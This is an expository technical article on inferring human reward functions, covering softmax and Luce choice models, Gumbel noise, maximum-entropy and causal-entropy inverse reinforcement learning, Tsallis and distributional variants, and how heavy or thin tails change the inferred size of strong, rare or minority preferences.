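# Exponential-family priors and likelihoods in inferring human reward functions

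## Inferring what someone wants from what they choose

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Economists have pursued the same aim for longer, and psychologists who study choice supplied much of the mathematics. All three fields try to find a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much a person wants it. For some tasks, such as chess, anyone can write the rule down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody can do that for considerate driving or a well-scrambled egg, so researchers have to infer the numbers from people's behaviour.

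In 2024, Barnes and colleagues inferred how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery by fitting a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that they know of no larger published application of this kind of inference.

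Programs that infer what someone wants from their choices usually rest on two assumptions: that the probability of a choice is exponential in its reward, and that, before any choices are observed, very large rewards are extremely improbable, as they would be under a bell curve. Both assumptions make the calculations easy, but whether they are adequate is an open question. It matters most for preferences that people rarely violate, that ordinary life rarely tests, or that few people hold, because the data on these are sparse and the inferred rewards depend heavily on what the modeller assumed.

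### One customer and ten lunches

Suppose a canteen offers vegetable soup and a ham sandwich every day, and over ten days a customer takes the soup nine times. Consider two reward functions she might have. Under the first she mildly prefers soup and takes it on 73.1 per cent of days. Under the second she strongly prefers it and takes it on 95.3 per cent. Each of these is a policy, which in this literature means a probability for each action in each situation. (Economists use the same word for taxes and laws.)

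The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the recorded choices if that reward function were the true one. For nine soups and one sandwich, in the order they happened, it is 0.731⁹ × 0.269, or about 0.016, for the mild preference, and 0.953⁹ × 0.047, or about 0.03, for the strong one. The choices are therefore roughly twice as probable under the strong preference. The prior is the probability an observer gave each reward function before the first lunch. The posterior is the probability of each afterwards, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to prior times likelihood. An observer who began at even odds ends with 66 per cent on the strong preference; one who began at four to one against it ends with 32 per cent. If the customer had taken soup all ten times, the first observer would have reached 93 per cent, so the one sandwich lowered that observer's probability by 27 points,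 even though the customer may have chosen it only because the soup smelt burnt that day.

IRL in the narrow sense works from demonstrations, which are usually sequences of choices. Turning left changes which choices a driver faces a minute later, so any evaluation of the turn has to include its later consequences. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, has states (where the driver is), actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward expected after it, and this value plays the role that reward alone plays in a one-off choice.

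Learning from comparisons requires less of the person. An experimenter shows the person two things, such as two summaries of an article, and the person picks the better one. A program then searches for a reward function under which the recorded choices are probable. Chatbot developers train reward models this way.

In both settings, inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are connected. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model and treat three as standard: perfect optimality, a noisy policy that maximises entropy alongside reward, and Boltzmann rationality. Perfect optimality, the assumption that people always take the best option, is too strict. Ties aside, a perfect maximiser in the same state takes the same action every time, so if the customer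 is one, a single choice of a sandwich rules out every reward function on which soup is better. Skalse and Abate also think that none of the three models will ever be quite right, since a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. This inaccuracy may not matter much to someone who only wants a robot to copy a demonstration, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cared about.

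### The softmax choice model

Boltzmann rationality is one name for the softmax choice model; economists call it multinomial logit. It gives option a the probability

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(b)),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option b on offer. The number β, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the person takes the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always taking the best. With two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

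P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability of choosing A over B depends on the rewards only through their gap, r(A) − r(B). With β = 1, each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of choosing A by e, about 2.7. A gap of 1 therefore gives a probability of 73.1 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95.3 per cent, the two percentages in the canteen example.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities in the softmax formula, and neither does doubling every reward while halving β, so choices can reveal at most β times the differences between rewards. On a single menu, the formula also rules out almost nothing. If β = 1 and each reward equals the logarithm of the frequency with which the person chose that option, the fit is perfect whatever she did, provided she chose every option at least once. Rawat and Rust make the same point about sequences of choices,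 where this trivial estimator also fits the behaviour perfectly but generally misses the true reward. The softmax model can be tested only when the same rewards have to hold across different menus, or when the rewards have to depend on features of the options in some restricted way.

### Luce's axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a condition on observable choices alone. His choice axiom is that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. If the customer takes soup three times as often as the sandwich when the canteen offers only those two, she must still choose them in that ratio after the canteen adds a salad.

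The odds of choosing option i over a fixed reference option can be written v(i). The axiom implies that the probabilities of any two options i and j have the ratio v(i)/v(j) on every menu that contains both. Since the probabilities on a menu add up to one, the probability of option i must be v(i) divided by the sum of the v's on that menu. Substituting v(i) = exp(β·r(i)) gives the softmax model. The v's are unique up to a common factor, so once β is fixed, the rewards are unique only up to an added constant.

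Experimenters can test the axiom, even with pairs alone, because it forces odds to multiply. A customer who takes soup over the sandwich at three to one, and the sandwich over the salad at two to one, must take soup over the salad at six to one. The best-known trouble comes from near-duplicates. Let soup, sandwich and salad be equally attractive, with a third of the choices each, and put a second pot of the same soup on the counter. Under Luce's rule the two pots now take half the choices between them, though nothing about the customer's appetite for soup has changed. (Economists tell this story with red and blue buses.)

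### Noise that yields Luce's rule

An older idea is that the randomness comes from the person. In 1927 the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and that the person chooses the option with the largest total at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone tentatively assumed that the disturbances were normally distributed and suggested that others might try different distributions.

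For pairs, Luce found that his predictions and Thurstone's were virtually identical. They become exactly identical, for menus of any size, if the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution (also called the double exponential or type 1 extreme value distribution), under which the probability of a disturbance below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Holman and Marley discovered this, and Yellott (1977) gives a short proof in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. A Gumbel disturbance has the same distribution as −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with mean one. So if β = 1 and each option's fixed value is written as log v, the chosen option is the one with the largest total log v − log Y, which is the one with the smallest Y/v. Y/v is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate v. The choice is therefore equivalent to a race between alarm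 clocks that ring at rates v(1), v(2) and so on. Clock i rings first with probability v(i) divided by the sum of the rates, which is Luce's rule.

Yellott showed that whether Gumbel noise is the only kind that reproduces Luce's rule depends on the size of the menu. If people only ever compare two things, other kinds also work, because the rule then requires only that the difference between the two noise terms have a logistic distribution. The known example, however, has a formula at least a page long, and nobody would adopt it as a theory of choice. Once the experiment includes menus of three as well as pairs, only Gumbel noise reproduces the rule. The economist Daniel McFadden had published a uniqueness proof in 1974, and Yellott had an earlier one of his own, but both needed extra assumptions about the noise.

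Yellott had also conjectured that choices among three options always determine the type of noise, but later refuted this in a note with two different noise distributions that give the same choice probabilities for three options. The theorem about Gumbel noise still holds, because such exceptions require a distribution whose characteristic function (a kind of Fourier transform) is zero somewhere, and the Gumbel's never is. The theorem requires the noise terms to be independent and to have the same distribution for every option. If they may be correlated, Yellott sees no hope of identifying their distribution from choices.

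He also offers a reason for singling out the Gumbel distribution. Someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk should presumably take coffee with the same probability whether the table holds one cup of each or five identical cups of each. Among random utility models with independent noise, only the Gumbel version guarantees this. It is easy to show that the Gumbel version does so. The largest of k Gumbel disturbances is again a Gumbel disturbance, shifted upwards by log k, so offering k copies of every option raises all the totals by the same amount and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This mild-sounding condition implies the whole of Luce's axiom, including its awkward prediction about the second pot of soup.

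Pairwise comparisons can reveal at most the link function, the curve that turns a reward gap into a choice probability. Gumbel noise gives a logistic curve, normal noise gives a normal curve, and exponential noise gives a Laplace curve. Yellott reports that all three curves closely fit a large body of pair-comparison data published by Dawkins in 1969, because their predictions are nearly the same. The predictions differ mainly where choices are close to unanimous, and few experiments collect enough answers there to detect the difference. A good fit to ordinary comparisons is therefore weak evidence about the tails.

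### The same formula in economics and machine learning

In 1987 John Rust extended random utility models to sequences of decisions. In his dynamic discrete choice models, each action has a reward plus a random shock that the decision-maker sees but the economist does not. If the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with scale σ, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's value, including its later consequences. This is the softmax model with β = 1/σ.

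Ziebart and colleagues derived the same policy in 2010 from a principle of maximum entropy, without mentioning shocks. Researchers took some time to connect the two literatures. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) pointed out that Rust's recursion for the value of a state is the same as Ziebart's. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) then compared the estimators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the two methods are equivalent because they follow the same gradient. By 2026, Rawat and Rust described maximum causal entropy IRL as nearly isomorphic to dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel shocks.

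The fields still disagree about what the noise means. Economists assume that the customer maximises perfectly and treat the shock as part of what she wants. On the day she chose the sandwich, she did prefer it, for a reason the observer could not see. In the entropy version, she likes randomising for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone cares about the entropy of their own behaviour. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, treats the sandwich as a mistake. Its likelihood has the softmax form, but it computes the value of each action as if the person would choose perfectly from the next step on, so its predictions for sequences of choices no longer exactly match those of Rust's model. Matejka and McKay gave a fourth explanation in 2015, showing that people can also end up choosing by a softmax rule when learning about their options takes effort.

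All these readings give the same likelihood for a one-off choice, so we can't use any record of lunches to tell which is right. But they differ in what a helpful program should do. If the sandwich expressed an unseen want, the program should leave her choice alone, but if it was a slip, the program should perhaps have handed her the soup. The readings also imply different values for having a choice. Suppose two options are both worth 0, with σ = 1. The pair is worth log 2, about 0.69, if the noise is an unseen want, because the customer can take whichever appeals more on the day, but it is worth nothing if the noise is error.

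Neither derivation shows that people choose this way. Luce's axiom is an empirical claim with known exceptions, and the case for Gumbel shocks rests largely on convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive but defend it because it saves computation, since the choice probabilities have no closed form with normal shocks.

### Exponential families and tails

The softmax model belongs to a larger class. A set of distributions is an exponential family if every member has a density of the form

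f(x) = h(x) · exp(θ·T(x) − A(θ)).

T(x) is a list of statistics of x, θ is a list of weights that picks out one member of the family, h(x) is a base measure shared by all members, and A(θ) makes the total probability one. The normal distributions are an exponential family with x and x² as the statistics. The softmax model is also an exponential family when the reward is a weighted sum of features, with the features as the statistics and the logarithm of the denominator as A. If the reward function is a neural network, its parameters no longer enter as a weighted sum, so the model is not an exponential family in those parameters, though the probability of a choice is still proportional to the exponential of its reward.

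A distribution is thin-tailed if the probability of a large deviation falls faster than any inverse power of the deviation's size, and heavy-tailed if it falls only as fast as some inverse power. The normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions are thin-tailed, while the Student-t distributions, which include the Cauchy, are heavy-tailed. The probability of a value more than ten units from the centre, in either direction, is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ for the standard normal, one in 11,000 for the standard logistic, and one in 16 for the standard Cauchy.

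The word "exponential" tempts people to run the two ideas together, and the Pareto distribution shows why they should not. For a fixed minimum m its density is α·m^α / x^(α+1) for every x above m. Rewrite the power of x as exp(−(α+1)·log x), and it has the required form, with log x as its only statistic. It is an exponential family. Yet the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, which falls only as a power, so its tail is heavy. The family is exponential in its statistic, and when the statistic is a logarithm the exponential turns back into a power. (The minimum has to be fixed. If it is unknown too, the range of possible values changes with the parameters, and the set is no longer an exponential family.)

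The same move applies to the choice model. In Luce's own notation, the odds of choosing A over B are v(A)/v(B), with no exponential. If v itself is taken to measure how much a person wants something, choices of the less-wanted option become rare only as a power of v. Both descriptions fit the same choices, so calling the model "exponential in reward" adds to Luce's axiom only when something besides the choices, such as money or a list of features, fixes the scale of reward.

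### Strong, seldom-tested and minority preferences

People call a preference rare but important in three quite different situations, and the canteen can supply an example of each.

When someone strongly prefers one option to another, the reward gap between them is large and the person rarely chooses the less preferred one. For example, a vegetarian offered soup or a ham sandwich at lunch will almost always take the soup. With β = 1, a gap of 5 implies one ham sandwich in about 149 lunches, and a gap of 10 implies one in about 22,000. A year of 250 lunches without any ham favours the larger gap by only about five to one, but if the vegetarian picked up a single ham sandwich by mistake during that year, the evidence would favour the smaller gap by about 28 to one. The estimated gap therefore depends on how the choice model treats very improbable events.

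A seldom-tested preference concerns situations that rarely or never occur in the data. Another customer is allergic to peanuts and would go to great lengths to avoid them, but the canteen never serves any. Her aversion may be far stronger than anything else in her reward function, yet the likelihood of her lunch choices is the same whatever its strength. The posterior for her aversion therefore equals the prior, unless the prior ties peanuts to something on the menu.

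A minority preference is one held by few of the people whose choices the analyst pools. Suppose one canteen customer in a hundred never eats pork, for religious reasons, and the other ninety-nine are equally likely to choose pork or chicken. Pork then has 49.5 per cent of the sales. An analyst who fits one reward function to all the customers finds a gap of 0.02 in favour of chicken, which describes neither group. The customers who avoid pork may face the choice every day and always choose chicken, but more data of the same kind will only make the estimate of 0.02 more precise. Fitting a separate reward function to each customer would reveal the preference, but each estimate would be based on far fewer lunches.

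## What maximum-entropy inference keeps from demonstrations

An analyst might want to learn from a taxi driver's trip records how much the driver dislikes left turns, slow streets and long detours. A common first step is to describe every stretch of road by features, such as its length, speed limit and the kind of turn that leads into it, and to assume that a trip's reward is a weighted sum of its feature totals. The analyst then only has to infer the weights. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed that, under this assumption, a program imitating the driver only has to match the average feature totals of her trips to get the same average reward, whatever her weights are.

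Inferring the weights is harder because many mixtures of routes have the same averages, and many sets of weights make a given route optimal, including the useless set in which every weight is zero. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved the ambiguity with a rule that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, which selects the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that reproduce the known averages. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the rule adds no preference between routes beyond what the averages require.

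### From averages to exponentials

Write f(ζ) for the list of feature totals on a path ζ, and f̃ for their average over the recorded trips. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

Attach a list of multipliers θ, one per feature, to the first constraint and a single multiplier λ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

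−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. This is the softmax choice model with whole paths as the options, θ·f(ζ) as the reward, and β absorbed into the weights. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the entropy. The reward weights themselves are the multipliers, and each one measures how fast the attainable entropy falls as the required average of its feature rises.

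The same weights also maximise the likelihood. The average log probability of the recorded paths is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the observed feature average minus the predicted one. If the driver makes three left turns per trip and the current weights predict five, the fitting procedure lowers the weight on left turns. It stops when the averages agree. Apart from the number of trips, the record enters this calculation only through f̃, which makes f̃ what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. Once the analyst has the averages, nothing else in the record can change the estimate.

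Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They described each trip by 22 feature totals and fitted one set of weights to all the drivers, using a fifth of the usable trips. They predicted the other 7,403 trips from origin and destination alone. On average, their model's most probable route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, against 77.3 per cent for the softmax model used in Bayesian IRL and 72.4 per cent for a model that always picks the fastest route. Log probability was 1.06 higher per trip than under the Bayesian IRL model, which makes a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable. The tests used ordinary trips, so they give little evidence of how the drivers would treat a dangerous road.

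The two softmax models differ in whether the options are whole paths or single actions. Suppose a driver can take three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. If she chooses among whole paths, each has probability one third. If she chooses turn by turn, as in the Bayesian IRL model, the separate route has probability one half and the other two have one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues treat the second result as a defect, because routes with equal rewards ought to be equally probable.

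### When outcomes are partly luck

In the Pittsburgh model, a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. In most other settings, the path depends on chance as well as choice. The 2008 paper only approximates this case, by multiplying the exponential of a path's reward by the probability of the random events along it. An action's weight is then the average of exp(reward) over everything that might follow.

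Averaging after exponentiating has odd effects on rare events. Suppose a detour always has reward 0, and a bridge has reward 0 except when it collapses, once in a thousand crossings, with reward −10,000. The bridge's average reward is −10, but its weight under the approximation is 0.999 plus a negligible amount, against 1 for the detour, so the driver takes the bridge on 49.97 per cent of trips. Making the collapse a million times worse would not change that figure. An analyst using this approximation could therefore never explain why people avoid the bridge by their fear of collapse. By contrast, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of +20 would make the driver choose the bridge almost every time.

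Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the trouble to information. A driver does not know whether the bridge will collapse when she decides to cross it, so a model of her choice must not condition on it. They replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions before it. The solution has a recursive form:

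Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation over it is outside the exponential. The model now evaluates the bridge by its average reward of −10, so the driver crosses it about once in 22,000 trips. When transitions are deterministic, the new model gives the same answers as the old one.

Maximising the ordinary entropy of whole trajectories also favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this by splitting that entropy into the causal entropy and a second term, which is larger when the world's own transitions are more random. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second term "bonus entropy".

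The causal version has the same gradient as the old one, observed feature averages minus predicted ones. Among all predictors that use only the feature averages and the dynamics, it is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what the person did. In a simulated test, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey gave the program five imperfect helicopter flights, and the controller it learned hovered at a lower true cost than the demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to large crowds of interacting agents and choosing the policy with maximum causal entropy among those that match the expert's long-run feature statistics.

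### People who settle for good enough

So far, entropy has represented the analyst's ignorance. A second derivation starts from the person's limits. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. One way to formalise this is to assume that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Maximising entropy under that constraint alone gives the softmax model again, with β as the multiplier. If ε is zero, β is infinite. If ε equals the shortfall of a random choice, β is zero, and if ε is larger still, β is negative and the person tends towards the worst options.

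This justifies the softmax formula for one menu, but not the use of the same β on every menu, on which the thin tail depends. With β = 1, the canteen customer who prefers soup by a gap of 1 eats the sandwich on 26.9 per cent of days, so her average loss is 0.269 per lunch. If she tolerates the same average loss when the gap is 10, she must choose the worse option with probability 0.269/10, or about one in 37. A constant β of 1 would have made it one in 22,000. The error rate of someone with a fixed tolerance ε is ε divided by the gap, so it falls only as a power of the gap. The softmax formula still describes each menu correctly, but her β has dropped from 1 to 0.36. An analyst who accepts the satisficing account must therefore also specify whether people hold β or ε constant as the stakes rise, because the derivation does not establish which.

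### A thousand trips with the same average

Because the estimate depends only on feature averages, very different demonstrations can lead to the same reward function. For example, suppose one feature is a hazard score and two drivers each make 1,000 trips with the same routes available. The first driver accepts a score of 0.01 on every trip, while the second makes 999 trips with a score of 0 and one with a score of 10. Both average 0.01. If their other feature averages also match, the likelihood is the same for both drivers at every value of the weights, so the estimates are equal, as are the posteriors under any shared prior.

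Most people would read the records differently. The first driver seems not to mind small hazards, while the second seems to avoid hazards altogether but once had an overriding reason not to, perhaps a passenger in labour.

The fitted model also describes the second driver badly. If the available routes are spread evenly over all hazard scores from zero upwards, the maximum-entropy distribution with a mean of 0.01 has the density 100·exp(−100x). The chance that a trip scores 10 or more is exp(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, yet her record contains such a trip, and it accounts for her entire average. The fitting procedure doesn't reveal this discrepancy because the averages match perfectly, so an analyst would have to compare the predictions with the individual trips to notice it.

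Adding features can fix this. The average of the squared hazard score is 0.0001 for the first driver and 0.1 for the second, so a model with that feature would give them different weights. Ziebart and colleagues matched averages of squares and products for the helicopter for a similar reason, because the costs were quadratic. An analyst could give each range of hazard scores its own feature to keep the whole histogram, but the weight on severe hazards would then depend on a single trip. If the reward function is a neural network, no short list of averages is generally enough. The information a linear model loses therefore depends on which features someone chose before looking at the data.

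Rare, large feature values also make the averages themselves unreliable. The error bounds in the 2008 paper hold when the features are bounded, and they widen as the range of feature values grows. If hazard scores can reach 10, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million trips to guarantee that the average is within 0.01 of its true value with 95 per cent confidence. A driver who takes the dangerous road with probability one in a thousand will not take it at all in 37 per cent of thousand-trip records. Her observed average is then zero, and the best-fitting weight diverges to minus infinity unless a prior or a penalty keeps it finite.

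### Other constraints and other entropies

Abbeel and Ng's result is a good reason to match feature averages, since it guarantees the imitator the same reward as the driver. But it doesn't support the assumption that people's choices become exponentially less likely as their reward falls. That assumption comes from combining Shannon's entropy (the −Σ P log P used so far) with a constraint on average reward, and changing either one changes how the probability of bad choices falls off.

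Maximum-entropy inference can also fix the average of log(1 + Δ) instead of the average of Δ, where Δ is the amount by which an option's reward falls short of the best on the menu. By the same derivation as before, the probability of an option is then proportional to exp(−k·log(1 + Δ)), which is (1 + Δ)⁻ᵏ, where k is the multiplier. The tail is now a power law, for the same reason that the Pareto distribution is both heavy-tailed and an exponential family. Constraining the average loss limits how large people's mistakes are on average, whereas constraining the average of its logarithm limits their typical order of magnitude and leaves room for an occasional very large mistake.

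The entropy can change too. The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed a family of entropies with an index q,

S = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1),

which approaches Shannon's as q approaches 1. Suppose that a person maximises β times her average reward plus S. Setting the derivative to zero gives

pᵢ^(q−1) = ((q − 1)/q)·(β·rᵢ − λ),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. If q is above 1, the right-hand side reaches zero at a finite reward, and every option below that threshold has probability zero. If q is below 1, the exponent on the left is negative, and solving for pᵢ gives a power law with exponent 1/(1 − q). At q = 1/2 each probability is (λ − β·rᵢ)⁻². When the gap Δ between two options is large, the better one has a probability close to 1, so λ − β·r is close to 1 for it, and the worse one has a probability of about (1 + βΔ)⁻².

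The table gives the percentage of choices that go to the worse of two options under each assumption, with β = 1 unless the row specifies otherwise.

| Entropy | What stays fixed | Gap 1 | Gap 5 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | β = 1 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.0045 |
| Shannon | average loss = 0.269 | 27 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Shannon, logarithmic constraint | k = 2 | 20 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | β = 1 | 22 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
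| Tsallis, q = 2 | β = 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The rows are similar at a gap of 1, but at a gap of 10 their nonzero values differ by a factor of up to 600. The q = 2 row is the most extreme because it gives mistakes zero probability at any gap of 2 or more. Under that model, if a vegetarian picks up a ham sandwich by mistake even once, her gap must be below 2. If she never does, no number of observed lunches can distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10.

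*Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) uses this index, q = 2, in a causal version for sequences of actions. It addresses the problem of robots sampling bad actions, which is separate from the problem of rare mistakes. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, and when there are many actions, the total probability of the bad ones becomes appreciable. A robot that samples from the policy therefore keeps doing things that no expert would do. Using q = 2 avoids this by allowing the policy to give bad actions zero probability. The guarantee also changes, since the policy now minimises the worst-case Brier score, which is half the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. The Brier score of a single prediction is at most 1, whereas the log loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the action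 taken approaches zero.

In Lee and colleagues' first simulation, an agent could head for any of four goals. The Tsallis version learned to reach all four, while a softmax version with the same number of components earned similar rewards but missed some of the goals. They also tested four simulated robots with 4 to 25 demonstrations and three random seeds, and report that the Tsallis version had the highest returns on three and tied with the softmax version on the fourth. They measured how well the program performed the task, not how closely it recovered the reward function, and the experts were computer policies, which do not make human slips. The results support thin tails for imitation but do not show whether q = 2 is a good assumption about people.

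*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) changes the entropy in a different way, which keeps the exponential form. It lets the scale of the noise vary from state to state. Mai, Chan and Jaillet disagree with Ziebart and colleagues about the three-route example. If two of the routes share almost their whole length, a driver would hardly regard them as separate, so the sensible probabilities are close to a half for the distinct route and a quarter for each of the overlapping ones. Their model gets these values by reducing the noise where the two overlapping routes part. On 1,832 taxi trajectories, it raised the log-likelihood of the held-out trips from −566.4 to −523.4, and the share of trips on which the predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the states rose from 63.5 to 67.1 per cent. Real drivers thus depart measurably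 from the standard model, at least in how they treat overlapping routes. However, choice probabilities at any one junction remain exponential in value, so the tail is as thin as before.

### Giving the reward itself a distribution

Changing the entropy changes the model of how people choose, but the method still compares demonstrator and program using averages. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) change this comparison in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the reward of each action as random, so the same action in the same state can turn out well or badly, and try to infer the reward's whole distribution.

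Standard methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrator's average return (the discounted sum of rewards) is at least as high as that of any other policy. Wu and colleagues ask for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every threshold z the demonstrator is no more likely than the competitor to end up below z. Their loss is the total amount by which this condition fails,

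∫ max(F_demonstrator(z) − F_program(z), 0) dz,

where F(z) is the probability of a return below z. The program's policy tries to raise this loss by earning higher returns than the demonstrator, and the reward distribution tries to lower it.

If the return of a trip is minus its hazard score, the steady taxi driver always gets −0.01, while the other gets 0 on 999 trips and −10 on one. Neither dominates, because the steady driver is more likely to fall below thresholds between −0.01 and 0, and the other is more likely to fall below those between −10 and −0.01. The area between their cumulative distributions is 0.00999 in each range. The two areas cancel in a difference of averages, but a loss that counts only one of them registers the mismatch. That loss still weights the rare trip by its probability times its size, so one severe event in a thousand contributes no more than a slight, constant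 difference.

The rest of the method defines a likelihood proportional to exp(−loss), adds a prior on the rewards, and fits an approximate posterior with a neural network. The policy maximises entropy plus a risk measure, such as the average return in the worst tenth of cases, that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. It is still a softmax policy, exponential in each action's risk-adjusted value.

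In a five-by-five grid, Wu and colleagues placed one goal with a reliable reward and one whose reward was normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. A risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both goals and the variance at the second, while a Bayesian IRL baseline missed the variance and assigned a high reward to an empty corner. But the demonstrations alone don't establish the variance, because a risk-neutral agent that liked the second goal less could have made the same ten trips. Inferring variance from avoidance requires assuming from the start that the agent is risk-averse.

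They also analysed 159 recorded sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour, such as sniffing and grooming, and compared the inferred rewards with dopamine measured in the animals' brains. The average inferred reward of an action correlated at about 0.3 with the average dopamine signal. A skewed reward distribution fitted better than a symmetric one.

The largest gains came on simulated robots with random penalties. One robot, HalfCheetah, lost 70 points with probability 0.1 whenever it ran too fast. From ten demonstrations, the method reached a return of 3,469, close to the expert's 3,540. Directly copying the expert's actions reached 2,828, and a method that matches averages reached 1,259. When Wu and colleagues kept the reward distribution but replaced the dominance loss with mean matching, performance fell from 1.0 to 0.22 on a scale from the worst variant to the best. Without random penalties,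 the advantage was less consistent. On the ordinary HalfCheetah task, the method scored 7,779, against 11,231 for a rival that used additional data. With the same amount of data, it scored 11,239.

The evidence about preferences over rare events is weaker than these numbers suggest. The paper describes the penalties as rare but catastrophic, yet they occurred on a tenth of the occasions when they could. The reward distributions in the experiments were normal or skew-normal. Wu and colleagues say that a heavy-tailed prior may suit tasks where rare but significant events dominate the returns. Their framework would accept one, since it needs only a distribution whose log-density or quantiles are differentiable, but they used a standard normal prior for the robot tasks because they took the true reward distribution to be unknown.

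## How the tail of the choice model sets the size of a strong preference

To infer a reward gap from choices between two options, an analyst inverts the link function, the curve that maps reward gaps to choice probabilities. If a customer takes soup over a sandwich on 90 per cent of days, the analyst looks for the gap at which the curve reaches 90 per cent. The usual curves diverge only near 100 per cent, so the estimated size of a strong preference depends mostly on the part of the curve where there is the least data to test it.

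### Three curves and three sizes

Besides the normal (or probit) and logistic curves, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, derive a curve from Cauchy noise. It is an arctangent:

P(A over B) = 1/2 + arctan(Δ)/π,

where Δ is the reward gap in units of the noise.

To compare the three curves on one scale, we define a gap of 1 as the gap at which people choose the better option 75 per cent of the time. The table gives the gap each curve then assigns to higher rates of agreement.

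| Choices of the better option | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 32 |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 6.3 | 318 |

Suppose the customer chooses soup over the sandwich 75 per cent of the time, and her other purchases show that she values the soup at one pound more. If she also refuses ham 99.9 per cent of the time, then avoiding ham is worth £4.60 to her under the normal curve, £6.30 under the logistic curve and £318 under the Cauchy curve. Each further tenfold drop in how often she accepts ham multiplies that value by about ten under the Cauchy curve. The same drop adds about £2.10 under the logistic curve, and a smaller amount each time under the normal curve.

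Every curve can fit an agreement rate of 99.9 per cent exactly, so more lunches with the same two dishes can't show which figure is right. A third dish helps because the gaps add up. If she takes A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, she should take A over C 99.5 per cent of the time under the normal curve, 98.8 under the logistic and 94.9 under the Cauchy. A couple of hundred choices between A and C would usually distinguish the Cauchy curve from the logistic, but distinguishing the logistic from the normal would take well over a thousand, even if the two 90 per cent figures were known exactly.

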